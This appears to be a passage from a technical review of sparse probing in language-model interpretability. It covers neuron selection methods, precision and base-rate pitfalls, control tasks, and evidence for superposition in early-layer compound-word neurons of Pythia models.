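Language and source are properties of a whole passage, and nobody knows in advance which tokens would activate a neuron for them. For texts labelled with these properties, Gurnee and colleagues therefore averaged each neuron's activation over a passage of up to 512 tokens and trained the probe on the averages.

The researchers tried to stop the probes from relying on shortcuts. The natural-language texts are proceedings of the European Parliament, whose opening lines can reveal the speaker's country, so they took a random stretch from each document. For code, they labelled files with an automatic classifier, kept only those it was at least 90% confident about, and skipped the first 50 tokens, which are often a licence notice. Accuracy was lowest for HTML and XML, probably because these files contain a lot of plain text. Some shortcuts remained, since the parliamentary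 texts all have a similar style and similar topics. They therefore cannot show how a neuron behaves on French novels or text messages.

Averaging discards information about which tokens activated the neuron. A neuron with an activation of 1 on every French token has the same average as one with an activation of 5 on every fifth token and 0 on the rest, so a neuron that responds only to French nouns can be mistaken for one that responds to French in general.

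Averaging can also make a weak signal look strong. Suppose a neuron's activation is higher on French tokens than on others, but only by a fifth of its standard deviation. If half the tokens are French, the best threshold classifies about 54% of single tokens correctly. If the activations varied independently from token to token, averaging over 512 of them would shrink the standard deviation by a factor of about 23, and the best threshold would classify almost 99% of passages correctly. Activations on neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the real effect is smaller, but a near-perfect score on averages is still weak evidence that the neuron can classify single tokens. Gurnee and colleagues therefore returned to token-by-token activations before describing any neuron as a detector of French or of Go code.

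### Selecting the neurons

A layer with 2,048 neurons contains about 1.4 billion sets of three neurons and nearly $10^{22}$ sets of eight, far too many to try one by one. Researchers use shortcuts, most of which score each neuron and keep the $k$ best. If $P$ is the set of positive examples, $N$ the set of negatives, and $a_{ij}$ the activation of neuron $j$ on example $i$, the simplest score is the mean difference:

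$$s_j = \left|\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i \in P} a_{ij} - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{i \in N} a_{ij}\right|$$

Gurnee and colleagues also used five other methods:

- The *F-statistic* compares the difference between the two groups with the variation inside each group, so a neuron doesn't score well merely because its activations are large.
- *Mutual information* measures how much the activation reduces uncertainty about the label, including through differences that don't affect the mean.
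- *L1 weights* come from a probe that uses all the neurons but pays a penalty for the total size of its weights, which pushes most of them to zero. The neurons with the largest remaining weights are the ones to keep.
- *Adaptive thresholding* trains a probe on many neurons, keeps those with the largest weights, retrains, and repeats with a smaller number each time.
- *Optimal sparse probing* searches over whole sets of neurons with an algorithm that can prove when no other set of the same size would do better on the training data.

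After each selection, the researchers trained a new logistic regression on the chosen neurons, so that differences in score reflect the choice of neurons and not the type of classifier. They left out adaptive thresholding from this comparison, as they used it mainly to follow one feature over many values of $k$. The scores are F1 scores (explained below), which range from 0 to 1. They are measured on held-out examples and averaged over models and features, using the best layer for each.

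| Method | F1 at k = 1 | F1 at k = 4 | F1 at k = 8 | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.690 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| L1 weights | 0.818 | 0.882 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.869 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.884 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

For a single neuron, the mean difference performs as well as any other method and takes a fraction of a second. With more neurons, the two methods that consider neurons jointly perform better, probably because they avoid duplication. If two neurons respond to French in almost the same way, scoring neurons one at a time selects both, although the second adds little. A joint method can replace the second with a neuron that covers the cases the first one misses.

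The close agreement between the methods may be partly due to their starting from the same shortlist. To save computing time, Gurnee and colleagues first narrowed each layer, which has 16,384 neurons in the biggest model, to the 1,024 with the largest mean difference. Optimal sparse probing considered only the top 50 and stopped after a minute, often before the search had finished for larger values of $k$. Its guarantee therefore covers only sets drawn from those 50 neurons, and only when the search finished.

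Gurnee and colleagues recommend using a fast method to find promising neurons and layers and a slower one to check them. Any of these methods can overlook a neuron that duplicates one already in the set. To find all the neurons for a feature, a researcher has to remove the ones already found and probe again.

### Comparing with random neurons

An F1 score is hard to interpret by itself because the baseline depends on the dataset. A classifier that always predicts positive has an F1 of $2p/(1+p)$, where $p$ is the share of positives, which is 0.33 when a fifth of the examples are positive and 0.67 when half are. Probes trained on random neurons are a better baseline because they use the same examples and procedure.

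Eight random neurons score a surprisingly high 0.755 on average, so a score of 0.75 from eight selected neurons would not show where the model represents the feature. One reason random neurons score so well is that labelled texts usually differ in many ways at once. French and English passages, for example, differ in their letters, word lengths and function words, and many neurons respond to such differences. Another reason is that the reported score is the best of up to 32 layers on the held-out examples, so chance can raise it. The comparison is still fair because this applies to random and selected neurons alike. Random neurons may even be a slightly demanding baseline, because they too were apparently drawn from the shortlist of 1,024.

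The baseline also shows that an improvement from $k = 1$ to $k = 8$ need not mean that the feature is distributed over several neurons. The score of random neurons rises by 0.18 over that range, while the scores of selected neurons rise by only 0.06 to 0.09, in part because they have less room to improve. The advantage of selected neurons over random ones is largest for a single neuron, at about 0.25, and falls to around 0.14 for eight.

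A similar problem affects sparse autoencoders, which represent a model's activations using a much larger set of learned units, only a few of which are active at a time. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained autoencoders with versions that kept one part at its random starting values. On sparse probing with the best five units, the partly random versions scored only 3% to 8% lower.

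Sparse probes fail on some features. Gurnee and colleagues looked for a "falsehood" neuron, using a set of true and false factual statements, and found none. Small probes did poorly, and accuracy kept improving up to about 1,024 neurons, where it reached 90% in the best layer. They suspect that even this large probe detected the model's response to an unexpected word rather than falsehood. Prefixes and suffixes also needed many neurons. The model may not need separate neurons for them, because the token's vector already contains that information.

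### Precision and recall

*Precision* is the share of the probe's yes answers that are correct, and *recall* is the share of positive examples to which it answers yes. If $TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

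When a neuron fits a feature imperfectly, its precision and recall hint at why. High recall with low precision means that the neuron also responds to other things, so it may be polysemantic or may represent a broader feature. Low recall with high precision suggests that it represents a narrower feature.

Gurnee and colleagues followed up one neuron of each kind in the largest model. Neuron 8915 of layer 8 had high recall and low precision for passive verbs because it is active on all of them, but also on neighbouring prepositions and on past participles that modify a noun, as in "the letter written yesterday". Neuron 7566 of layer 9 had high precision and low recall for verbs. It is active on most verbs, particularly infinitives, but not on passive verbs or on certain participles. Each neuron seems to respond to a grammatical category that doesn't match the dataset's labels, rather than to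 a random mixture.

The balance between precision and recall also depends on the class weights used in training. Gurnee and colleagues gave the two classes equal total weight. With 20% positives, a missed positive then counts four times as much as a false positive, which favours recall. All their compound-word neurons had higher recall than precision. Polysemanticity would produce that result, but the weighting may account for some of it.

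*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) provides some independent support for using F1. It tested 18 measures of how well a description fits a neuron. A sound measure should fall when the description becomes too narrow or too broad. For example, if a neuron is active on cats and dogs, "pet" should score higher than "dog" or "animal".

Oikarinen and colleagues use the terms "precision" and "recall" the other way round. Under the definitions above, recall is perfect for both "pet" and "dog", and precision is perfect for both "pet" and "animal". F1 is highest for "pet", and it was one of only five measures to pass their tests.

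The mean difference failed, so it is a poor way to confirm candidates, though a good way to find them. AUC, which many recent studies report in place of F1, also failed. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. If a neuron is active on exactly 1% of tokens and the label covers only half of those, the F1 is 0.67, low enough to show the problem. The AUC is 0.9975, because the active tokens without the label are a tiny fraction of all the negatives.

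### Rare features and base rates

Precision depends on how common the feature is in the dataset, and researchers make rare features far more common than they are in ordinary text. If a neuron has recall $r$ and is active on a fraction $f$ of the negatives, its precision for a feature of density $p$ is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}$$

Take a neuron with a recall of 95% that is active on 0.5% of negatives.

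| Density of the feature | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98% | 0.96 |
| 1% | 66% | 0.78 |
| 0.1% | 16% | 0.27 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2% | 0.004 |

The neuron is the same in every row. In a dataset with 20% positives, it looks dedicated to the feature. But in 10 million tokens of ordinary text, a feature with a density of 1 in 100,000 occurs 100 times, and the neuron is active on 95 of those occurrences and on about 50,000 other tokens.

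A larger dataset of the same kind wouldn't help much. Suppose a neuron is active on none of 8,000 randomly chosen negatives. Its true false positive rate is then below about 0.04%, with 95% confidence. But at a density of 1 in 100,000, a rate just under that limit still means a precision of only 2.5%. The compound-word datasets offer even less assurance, because their 8,000 negatives are not a random sample of text.

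Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95 on a dataset of title tokens and randomly chosen other tokens. But titles made up less than half of all the tokens that activated it. The rest were section headings, which are too rare among random tokens to affect the score. This neuron may well be monosemantic, with "title or heading" as its feature. However, a neuron that activated on titles and dozens of unrelated phrases could have the same score, and only reading the false positives can distinguish the two cases. That requires recording the neuron's activations on a large amount of ordinary text after the probe has found it.

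### Objections to probes in general

An older criticism of probes also applies to those limited to a few neurons. A probe may learn the task by itself, even if the model represents nothing relevant. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it kept wherever it appeared. The model cannot have learned these random labels, so a probe can only succeed by identifying the word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang called the gap between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on this control task the probe's *selectivity*.

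On ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe identified the real part of speech with 97.2% accuracy and the random one with 71.2%. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the probe with the hidden layer could have achieved most of its score by memorising which label goes with each word.

Gurnee and colleagues reply that a sparse probe has almost no capacity to memorise. A one-neuron probe has only a weight and a bias, and choosing the neuron adds little freedom. If all 524,288 neurons of the largest model produced random yes-or-no outputs, one would expect the best of them to fit only about 19 arbitrary labels perfectly, and the datasets contain thousands. The reply seems convincing about memorisation, but a small probe can still rely on the wrong property of the text.

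Control tasks have limits too. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that seemed unusually selective in other experiments reached 74.48% accuracy on a control task, so the paper questioned the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents selectivity as a way to check whether a probe's accuracy reflects the model. Researchers now also adapt the control to test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which intermediate states would help a model solve a task. Earlier states helped more often, so a probe could have done well by recognising a state's position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes outperformed it. The hard negatives for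 compound words similarly remove the shortcut of recognising one word.

The other criticism concerns studies that rank units by their relevance to a feature. Antverg and Belinkov (2021) pointed out in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* that these studies often judged a ranking by the accuracy of the same probe that had produced it. They examined the 768 numbers that the multilingual model M-BERT uses to represent a word. They called these numbers neurons, although they are not MLP neurons, which is what the word means here. Across 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer, they paired two types of classifier with several rankings. In about half the combinations, one classifier did better with a random or reversed ranking than the other did with its own best ranking, so high accuracy can come from a good classifier even when the units are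 badly chosen.

Gurnee and colleagues answer this with optimal sparse probing, which can prove that a choice of neurons is the best one, but the shortlist and the time limit narrow that guarantee. Their comparison of selection methods is probably the better answer, because it used the same type of classifier throughout and included random neurons.

Antverg and Belinkov also showed that a model can contain information it doesn't use. They changed selected units and checked whether the model's predictions changed as expected, for instance from the masculine to the feminine form of a Spanish word. Ranking units by mean difference usually gave lower probe accuracy than the other rankings, but it was the best at finding units that the model used. This gives some support to sparse probing, which relies heavily on the mean difference.

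Shifting 50 units in the second layer towards the other gender changed 37% of predictions to a different form of the same word, but ablating the same units by setting them to zero had almost no effect. An ablation that changes nothing is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use a unit.

Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that predict a person's gender and occupation, and whether the person is alive, but ablating these neurons one at a time barely affected the model's answers to questions about those facts. They suggested that an earlier layer had already computed the fact, or that other neurons compensated for the loss. They accept that probing gives little evidence about causes, and they had more success ablating neurons for languages and code.

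### Sparse probing since 2025

In 2025 and 2026, researchers used k-sparse probes mostly to evaluate sparse autoencoders. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for autoencoders, includes sparse probing. The reasoning, according to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), is that high accuracy at small $k$ means that concepts line up with few units. Others use the probes to search for units. *Feature Hedging* (2025), for example, uses probes with $k = 1$ to find the single best unit for a concept.

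Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks and tested whether autoencoder units gave better probes than the original activations. They selected 16 or 128 units by mean difference and compared probes on those units with ordinary methods, such as logistic regression on all the activations. Adding the autoencoder probes to the available methods gave no consistent improvement, whether data were plentiful, scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled. Positives made up as little as 5% of their unbalanced datasets, which is still thousands of times the frequency of a typical phrase in ordinary text.

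One of their tasks was to detect the phrase "living room", which is also among the 21 compound words. The eight units with the largest mean difference included one for mentions of living rooms and another for objects and materials in scientific experiments. A probe using all eight did worse on texts unlike its training data than a probe using only the most relevant unit. The mean difference had selected units that separated the examples in the dataset by chance, and using more units brought in more of them.

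The choice of tasks also affects comparisons between methods. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduced a new type of autoencoder that clearly outperformed the alternatives on SAEBench's probing tasks but only marginally on the 113 tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues.

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with transcoders on the same 113 tasks. Transcoders are learned replacements for an MLP layer that have many more units. In eight models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, the best single neuron had an average AUC between 0.84 and 0.88, and the best single transcoder unit between 0.79 and 0.85. Neurons scored higher at every value of $k$. Both ranges are somewhat optimistic because they use the layer with the best test score for each task.

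Shabalin and Piotrowski nevertheless concluded that sparse probing is the wrong way to establish whether a unit represents a concept. Their bigram experiment, in which the selected neurons were most active on other text, is an example of the base-rate problem. They required each bigram to occur at least 3,000 times in a billion tokens, so the rarest occur about three times per million. A neuron active on 0.5% of other tokens would have about 5,000 false positives per million.

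Transcoder units can have the same problem as neurons. Two transcoders trained on Qwen 3 4B had units that detected the bigrams with the same AUC. However, the text on which each selected unit was most active contained the bigram in 21.7% of cases for one transcoder and 2.6% for the other.

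## Compound words in early layers: a test for shared neurons

The idea that early layers join tokens into larger units came from the SoLU models. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) calls this *detokenization* and gives the example of neurons that responded to "Libert" and "arian" as the single word "Libertarian". Gurnee and colleagues used compound words to test both this idea and whether the neurons that do the joining are shared.

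### Why phrases should share neurons

Gurnee and colleagues expected bigrams to share neurons because bigrams are numerous, mutually exclusive and either present or absent. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, roughly the size of Pythia's, allows 2.5 billion bigrams. Most never occur, but even the common ones could far outnumber the 2,048 neurons in a layer of the smallest Pythia model. Phrases are mutually exclusive only if they have the same length, since "human rights" and "universal human rights" can end at the same token.

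On-off features may also be easier to fit into a few dimensions than continuous ones. Toy models trained on continuous features tended to fit no more than five of them into two dimensions. In a later toy study, networks that memorised on-off items fitted many more with little loss. Gurnee and colleagues draw this comparison but note that it is confounded, because the memorised items were also mutually exclusive.

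Bigrams are also easy to detect. An attention head can carry the information that the previous token was "social" to the position of "security", and a neuron can add this to the signal for "security" and apply a threshold. The neuron's lowest activation with the phrase is then well above its highest activation without it, which leaves room for some interference. By contrast, detecting that a text is French requires combining many weak cues, and no threshold separates French from other text as cleanly. The model may in effect represent a probability, which even slight interference would distort.

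### From single neurons to wider text

Gurnee and colleagues trained probes to separate each of 21 compounds from phrases that contain only one of its words. They excluded layer 0, the first layer, from this analysis. In Pythia, the attention and MLP parts of a layer receive the same input, so the MLP in layer 0 receives only the current token, and layer 1 is the earliest layer whose MLP can detect a bigram.

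For each compound, the researchers found many single neurons that separated the two groups almost perfectly. Sharing should make a probe with one neuron noticeably worse than a probe with several, so this result alone would count against sharing. It would suggest that the model has a "social security" neuron and a "prime factors" neuron.

The researchers then recorded such neurons on a much wider range of text and found them active on a huge variety of unrelated n-grams. Their main example is neuron 111 of layer 1 in the smallest model, which has German words beginning with "Schönhe" among its strongest responses. They recorded its activity over 300 million tokens, and even the long list of phrases that resulted covers only a small part of what activates it. A later layer could not distinguish "prime factors" from "International Coven" using this neuron's activation alone.

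Neuron 0 of layer 1 behaves similarly in all seven Pythia models. Neuron numbers are arbitrary, so picking neuron 0 is much like picking one at random. Finding similar behavior all seven times suggests that such neurons are common in that layer.

Looking only at the examples that activate a neuron most strongly would have missed the problem, because those examples often share a theme even when the neuron has no consistent theme overall. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 experiment in which the top examples for random directions formed coherent patterns about as often as those for trained neurons.

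The opposite mistake is also possible, because phrases that look unrelated may share a word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) warns that shared words can distort measures of superposition. In the models it examined, which include Pythia 1B, at most 1.8% of the MLP neurons in any layer distinguished strongly between different senses of the same word. A neuron active on "prime factors" and "risk factors" may therefore just detect "factors". That can't explain neuron 111, since "prime factors" and "International Coven" share no words.

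### How a sum of shared neurons can identify one phrase

Even if each neuron is active on many phrases, a model could recognise a particular phrase by combining several neurons. Gurnee and colleagues took three neurons from the same layer that were all active on "social security" and much less active on phrases with only one of the two words. Each neuron also responded to many other inputs, some more strongly than to "social security". But the sum of the three activations was higher for "social security" than for nearly every other combination of tokens the researchers observed.

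An invented example shows how this can work. Neurons A, B and C have the following activations at the last token of each phrase:

| Phrase | A | B | C | A + B + C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| social security | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| social media | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| national security | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| prime factors | 7 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| credit card | 5 | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| high school | 6 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| living room | 0 | 5 | 4 | 9 |

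Each of these neurons separates "social security" from "social media" and "national security", so each would get a perfect score on a dataset like the one for compound words. But none of them identifies the phrase in wider text. Neuron A, for example, is more active on "prime factors", "credit card" and "high school" than on "social security". Adding the activations of two neurons isn't enough, because some other phrase always has a higher total. For A + B, "credit card" has 9 and "social security" has 8. With all three added, a threshold of 10 picks out "social security" alone, because no other phrase activates all three neurons strongly.

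The same neurons can identify other phrases if some of the signs change. Among the phrases in the table, A + B − C exceeds 7 only for "credit card", and B + C − A exceeds 7 only for "living room". Similar combinations work for "high school" and "prime factors", so three neurons can distinguish five phrases.

The scheme works only if the phrases are mutually exclusive. If "credit card" and "living room" could end at the same token and their activations added up, the total would be 18, and the threshold would wrongly indicate "social security".

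Hänni and colleagues' method for detecting pairs of inputs works on the same principle. But in a trained model, nobody knows in advance which inputs each neuron combines, so researchers have to find the right neurons by probing.

Gurnee and colleagues believed that "social security" was the first example of superposition among neurons in a real language model, and they published similar plots for all 21 compounds from layers 1 to 3 of Pythia 1B. The plots show that phrases can be recovered from polysemantic neurons. However, the researchers showed this separation only on the text they examined, and they could have missed a very rare phrase that activates all three neurons. Several neurons can also together represent a feature because each represents a part of it, which is not superposition.

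### Neurons against random directions

The sum A + B + C is a direction in activation space. If the layer arranged phrases without regard to the neuron axes, a random direction should detect a compound as well as a single neuron does.

Gurnee and colleagues tested this in layers 1 to 4 of Pythia 1B, which has 8,192 neurons per layer. For each compound, they selected the 100 neurons with the largest mean difference, trained a one-neuron probe on each, and kept the 50 with the best F1 scores on held-out examples. They repeated the procedure after multiplying the activations by a random matrix, which turned each coordinate into a random mixture of all the neurons. They averaged the results over five such matrices.

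The neurons predicted the compounds better than the random directions did. Usually one to five neurons stood out for a compound, but the rest of the top 50 also had high scores. The researchers compared this to the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, in which a feature can have one main neuron and a tail of less important ones.

Even when the top few neurons already separate the examples, additional neurons can widen the gap between activations with and without the phrase. Separation alone leaves little protection against interference. Suppose the lowest activation with the phrase is 5.1 and the highest without it is 5.0. A probe could still classify every example correctly, but a later layer would receive almost the same signal in both cases.

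F1 doesn't reflect the size of that gap, so the researchers also measured the logistic loss, which keeps falling as the probe assigns higher probability to the correct answers. As $k$ grew, the loss on held-out examples fell along a power law, meaning that each doubling of $k$ reduced it by about the same proportion. The curve then had a kink, after which adding neurons brought no improvement. Gurnee and colleagues thought the kink might indicate how many neurons the model uses for a compound.

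That reading is speculative. The loss also stops falling once a probe has used all the differences between the examples in its dataset, and here every negative example contained one of the two words. Telling "social security" apart from "credit card" and thousands of other phrases could well take more neurons. Gurnee and colleagues suspected that the easy task made neurons look less special than they are, because random directions could pick up other clues in the surrounding text.

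The comparison supports the view that neurons are meaningful units in these layers and counts against the idea that the features merely lie along rotated axes. It doesn't favour shared neurons over dedicated ones, since a dedicated neuron would also outperform a random direction. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) made the same kind of comparison for coordinates of the residual stream, and states explicitly that it tests whether a unit carries more information than a random direction, not whether the unit represents a single feature. The paper found a subtle advantage for single coordinates. It also included a control that the compound-word experiment lacked, a model with random weights, where the advantage was slightly above zero.

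A control of that kind would help with the sums of neurons too. Shi and colleagues point to a result by Hänni and colleagues that a weighted sum of neurons can detect any pair of inputs even in a suitable MLP layer with random weights. The error shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{m}$ for $m$ neurons, so three arbitrary neurons would give a very noisy answer. But the three neurons for "social security" were found by searching a whole layer, and nobody knows how well the best three neurons of an untrained layer would do.

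### A fingerprint in the weights

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for evidence in the model's weights, which don't depend on the choice of text. They reasoned from an idealised case in which $n$ mutually exclusive on-off features must be stored in two dimensions and recovered without error.

The features' directions are spaced equally around a circle of radius $\alpha$, so each has a weight vector of length $\alpha$. When feature $i$ is present, the output for feature $j$ is

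$$\text{ReLU}\left(\alpha^2 \cos\frac{2\pi (i-j)}{n} + b\right)$$

For the feature that is present, the cosine is 1 and the output must be 1, so $\alpha^2 + b = 1$. Its two neighbours on the circle receive the strongest interference, and their outputs must be 0. The smallest radius that works brings their value before the ReLU to exactly 0, which gives

$$\alpha^2\left(1 - \cos\frac{2\pi}{n}\right) = 1, \qquad b = -\alpha^2 \cos\frac{2\pi}{n}$$

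With five features, $\alpha$ is about 1.20 and $b$ about −0.45. The feature that is present produces $1.45 - 0.45 = 1$. Each neighbour produces $0.45 - 0.45 = 0$, and the two features on the far side produce negative values, which the ReLU turns into 0.

As the number of features on the circle increases, neighbouring directions become more similar. The weights must grow to distinguish the features, and the bias must become more negative to cancel the interference.

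| Features on the circle | Weight length α | Bias b | b × α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.20 | −0.45 | −0.54 |
| 21 | 4.74 | −21.5 | −102 |
| 100 | 22.5 | −506 | −11,400 |

Gurnee and colleagues used the product in the last column as their measure. The formula they printed for it gives only the bias, so the values here come from multiplying the two quantities directly. The bias and the product both fall steadily as the number of features grows, so the error doesn't affect their argument.

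With 21 features packed this way, the one that is present produces 22.5 before the bias and its neighbours produce 21.5, so an error of 5% could confuse them. A real layer has hundreds or thousands of dimensions and needn't pack its features so tightly, but the same combination of large weights and negative biases should appear wherever a model has to suppress a lot of interference.

The researchers calculated the product for every neuron in all seven models. Early layers differed sharply from later ones, with the large input weights and large negative biases that the construction predicts. They inferred from this that the first quarter of the MLP layers uses substantially more superposition than the rest.

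### Other reasons for the same weights

The construction describes features stored in too few dimensions, as in the residual stream. Each feature has its own output neuron, which is active only for that feature, so the neurons with large weights and negative biases are monosemantic. Taken literally, the fingerprint would indicate a crowded residual stream but would not show whether the neurons are shared.

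Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their construction concerns the residual stream and that something other than superposition could explain the weights. They expected a layer with fewer neurons than features to suppress interference in much the same way, and thought that crowding in the stream might accompany crowding among the neurons. Both guesses are reasonable, but the measurement doesn't test them.

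A neuron dedicated to a single phrase can also have a negative product of weight length and bias. For example, a neuron that detects "social security" by computing $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ has a weight vector of length $\sqrt{2}$ and a bias of −1, so the product is −1.4. Tripling the neuron's response triples both the weights and the bias, which makes the product −12.7. A layer full of such detectors would therefore differ from later layers on this measure even if no neurons were shared.

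In some networks, monosemantic neurons can be recognized by their negative biases. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, trained small networks to recover 512 rare features from 64 input dimensions. In networks with 1,024 neurons, the monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, while the polysemantic ones had small positive biases. Initializing the biases around −1 reliably produced mostly monosemantic neurons without increasing the loss. These networks had more neurons than features, so features didn't need to share neurons. A layer with more features than neurons might behave differently.

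*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) found a related pattern in language models. Universal neurons, which have counterparts in separately trained models, tended to have larger weights and larger negative biases than other neurons in the same layer. They were also inactive most of the time and occasionally very active, as one would expect of neurons that detect a single feature. Within a layer, the supposed sign of superposition is therefore more common among neurons that are probably monosemantic. The study compared neurons within layers, so it doesn't contradict the difference between early and late layers, but it makes superposition a less convincing explanation for that difference.

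Interventions give better evidence that early layers join tokens. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) split words that have their own token, such as "poor", into two pieces, such as "po" and "or", and gave them to the 7-billion-parameter model Llama 2. They then compared the model's internal states for the split and intact words near the end of the model. Among words that the model put back together, the cosine similarity was about 0.95, where 1 means that the two states point in the same direction. Setting the output of the layer 1 MLP to zero at the last piece reduced the similarity to 0.78. Doing the same to any MLP after layer 3 had almost no effect.

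Busigin and Pinter also compared pairs of split words that share a first piece, such as "folder" and "food", where the model succeeded with one and failed with the other. When they transferred the layer 1 MLP output from the successful word to the failed one, the model's state moved 53% of the way towards the successful word. Transferring the attention output from the same layer made almost no difference, because it carried much the same information about the first piece in both cases. The MLP therefore combines the pieces. Across twelve models, most of the joining happened within the first 6% to 30% of layers, close to the first quarter that Gurnee and colleagues had identified.

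These interventions changed the output of a whole MLP layer, so they would have given the same result whether the neurons were shared or dedicated. They also used single words that the researchers had split artificially, and joining the two words of a compound may work differently.

### Whether features outnumber neurons

The compound-word experiment can't establish superposition by itself because it covers only 21 features. Layer 1 of the smallest Pythia model has enough neurons for each feature to have its own, with more than 2,000 left over.

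Gurnee and colleagues argued that features outnumber neurons because language models contain so much information. GPT-3 has about 5 million neurons, and they thought it likely that the model has information about more people than that. A full name takes at least two tokens and usually more. They considered it impossible to store the facts about all these people as weighted sums of token vectors, so they concluded that the model must use some nonlinearity to detect particular sequences of tokens. They added that models respond appropriately to a vast number of phrases and other repeated patterns.

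This argument is plausible but rests on an estimate. If GPT-3's neurons detect more than 5 million names, at least one of its layers must detect more names than it has neurons. That layer doesn't have to be an early one, and GPT-3 wasn't among the models tested. The smallest Pythia model has far fewer neurons but has also learned far less about the world.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, came closer to a count. They used sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained on that same small model, and calculated each unit's share $p_i$ of the total activation. Their estimate of the number of features is

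$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}$$

$F$ is 1,000 if 1,000 units are equally active, and much lower if a few units account for most of the activity. The estimate was highest for the MLP in layer 1, which contains neuron 111. The paper gives two values for this peak, 5,600 in the text and 10,000 in a figure, which would mean about 2.7 or 4.9 features for each of the layer's 2,048 neurons. It also reports a ratio of 20, which fits dividing 10,000 by the 512 dimensions of the layer's output better than dividing by the number of neurons.

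Either value would put the layer in superposition. However, Bereska and colleagues caution that the totals depend on the autoencoder, and consider comparisons made with the same settings more reliable than absolute numbers. Their measure also gives little weight to rarely active units. About 21,000 units were active at least occasionally in layer 1, but any that detect particular phrases would add very little to the estimate.

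## Ruling out other explanations of a shared neuron

Without a reliable count of a layer's features, the case for superposition depends on ruling out other explanations for two kinds of result. A probe may do badly with one neuron but well with several, or a neuron may respond to seemingly unrelated inputs.

### Unions of narrower features

Suppose a probe for "athlete" fails with one neuron and succeeds with three. The model may have separate neurons for footballers, baseball players and basketball players, and none for athletes in general. If each sport supplies a third of the positive examples, the footballer neuron has perfect precision but a recall of 1/3, so its F1 is 0.5. The three neurons together reach an F1 of 1. Three polysemantic neurons that share a single athlete feature could produce the same scores.

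Gurnee and colleagues suggest checking which neurons are active together. In a union, each athlete activates only one of the three neurons. In the kind of sharing they described for "social security", the phrase activates all three at once. The check takes little extra work because it uses activations the researcher has already recorded. The result is less clear when the narrower features overlap, as they do for someone who plays two sports.

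When a neuron responds to a union of features, those features may also differ from the ones the labels suggest. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seemed to detect particular types of athlete, and then computed each neuron's average activation for every token in the vocabulary. Most of these neurons responded to anything connected with one sport, including the names of its players, but the supposed hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada.

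### Compositions of independent features

Co-activation does not help with a feature such as "living female footballer". A model would probably represent this with one neuron for living people, one for women and one for football, and Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons for a person's gender and for whether the person is alive. If each neuron has an activation of 1 when its property is present and 0 otherwise, the sum reaches 3 only for living female footballers. A probe using all three neurons can then identify them perfectly, while a probe using only one does poorly because most people with one of the properties don't have both of the others.

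In a composition, the "living", "female" and "footballer" neurons are all active on every living female footballer, as they would be in superposition. The two cases differ on the negative examples. In a composition, the "living" neuron is also active on living male politicians and inactive on dead female footballers. A researcher could collect names for all eight combinations of living or dead, female or male, and footballer or not, and test whether each neuron follows just one of the three properties. This test would still miss properties that the model combines across several layers, a complication that Gurnee and colleagues left for later work.

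The compound-word results rule out the possibility that the model represents "social security" by combining a neuron for "social" with one for "security", because the selected neurons were mostly inactive on phrases with only one of the two words. The model could still be combining neurons for topics, such as one for government benefits and another for retirement. Those neurons would also be inactive on "social media" and "national security", which involve neither topic.

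Compositions can also distort a count of features. In an example from Elhage and colleagues, four neurons for shapes and four for colours can represent 16 coloured shapes. Counting each coloured shape as a feature would give twice as many features as neurons, although there are only eight properties, four shapes and four colours.

### Facets and correlated features

A cutlery neuron responds to both knives and forks, which are related in meaning. According to *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), Nguyen and colleagues called such neurons "multifaceted" in 2016. The paper uses "polysemantic" only for neurons that respond to unrelated features, such as one in an image model that responds to two types of animal face and to car bodies.

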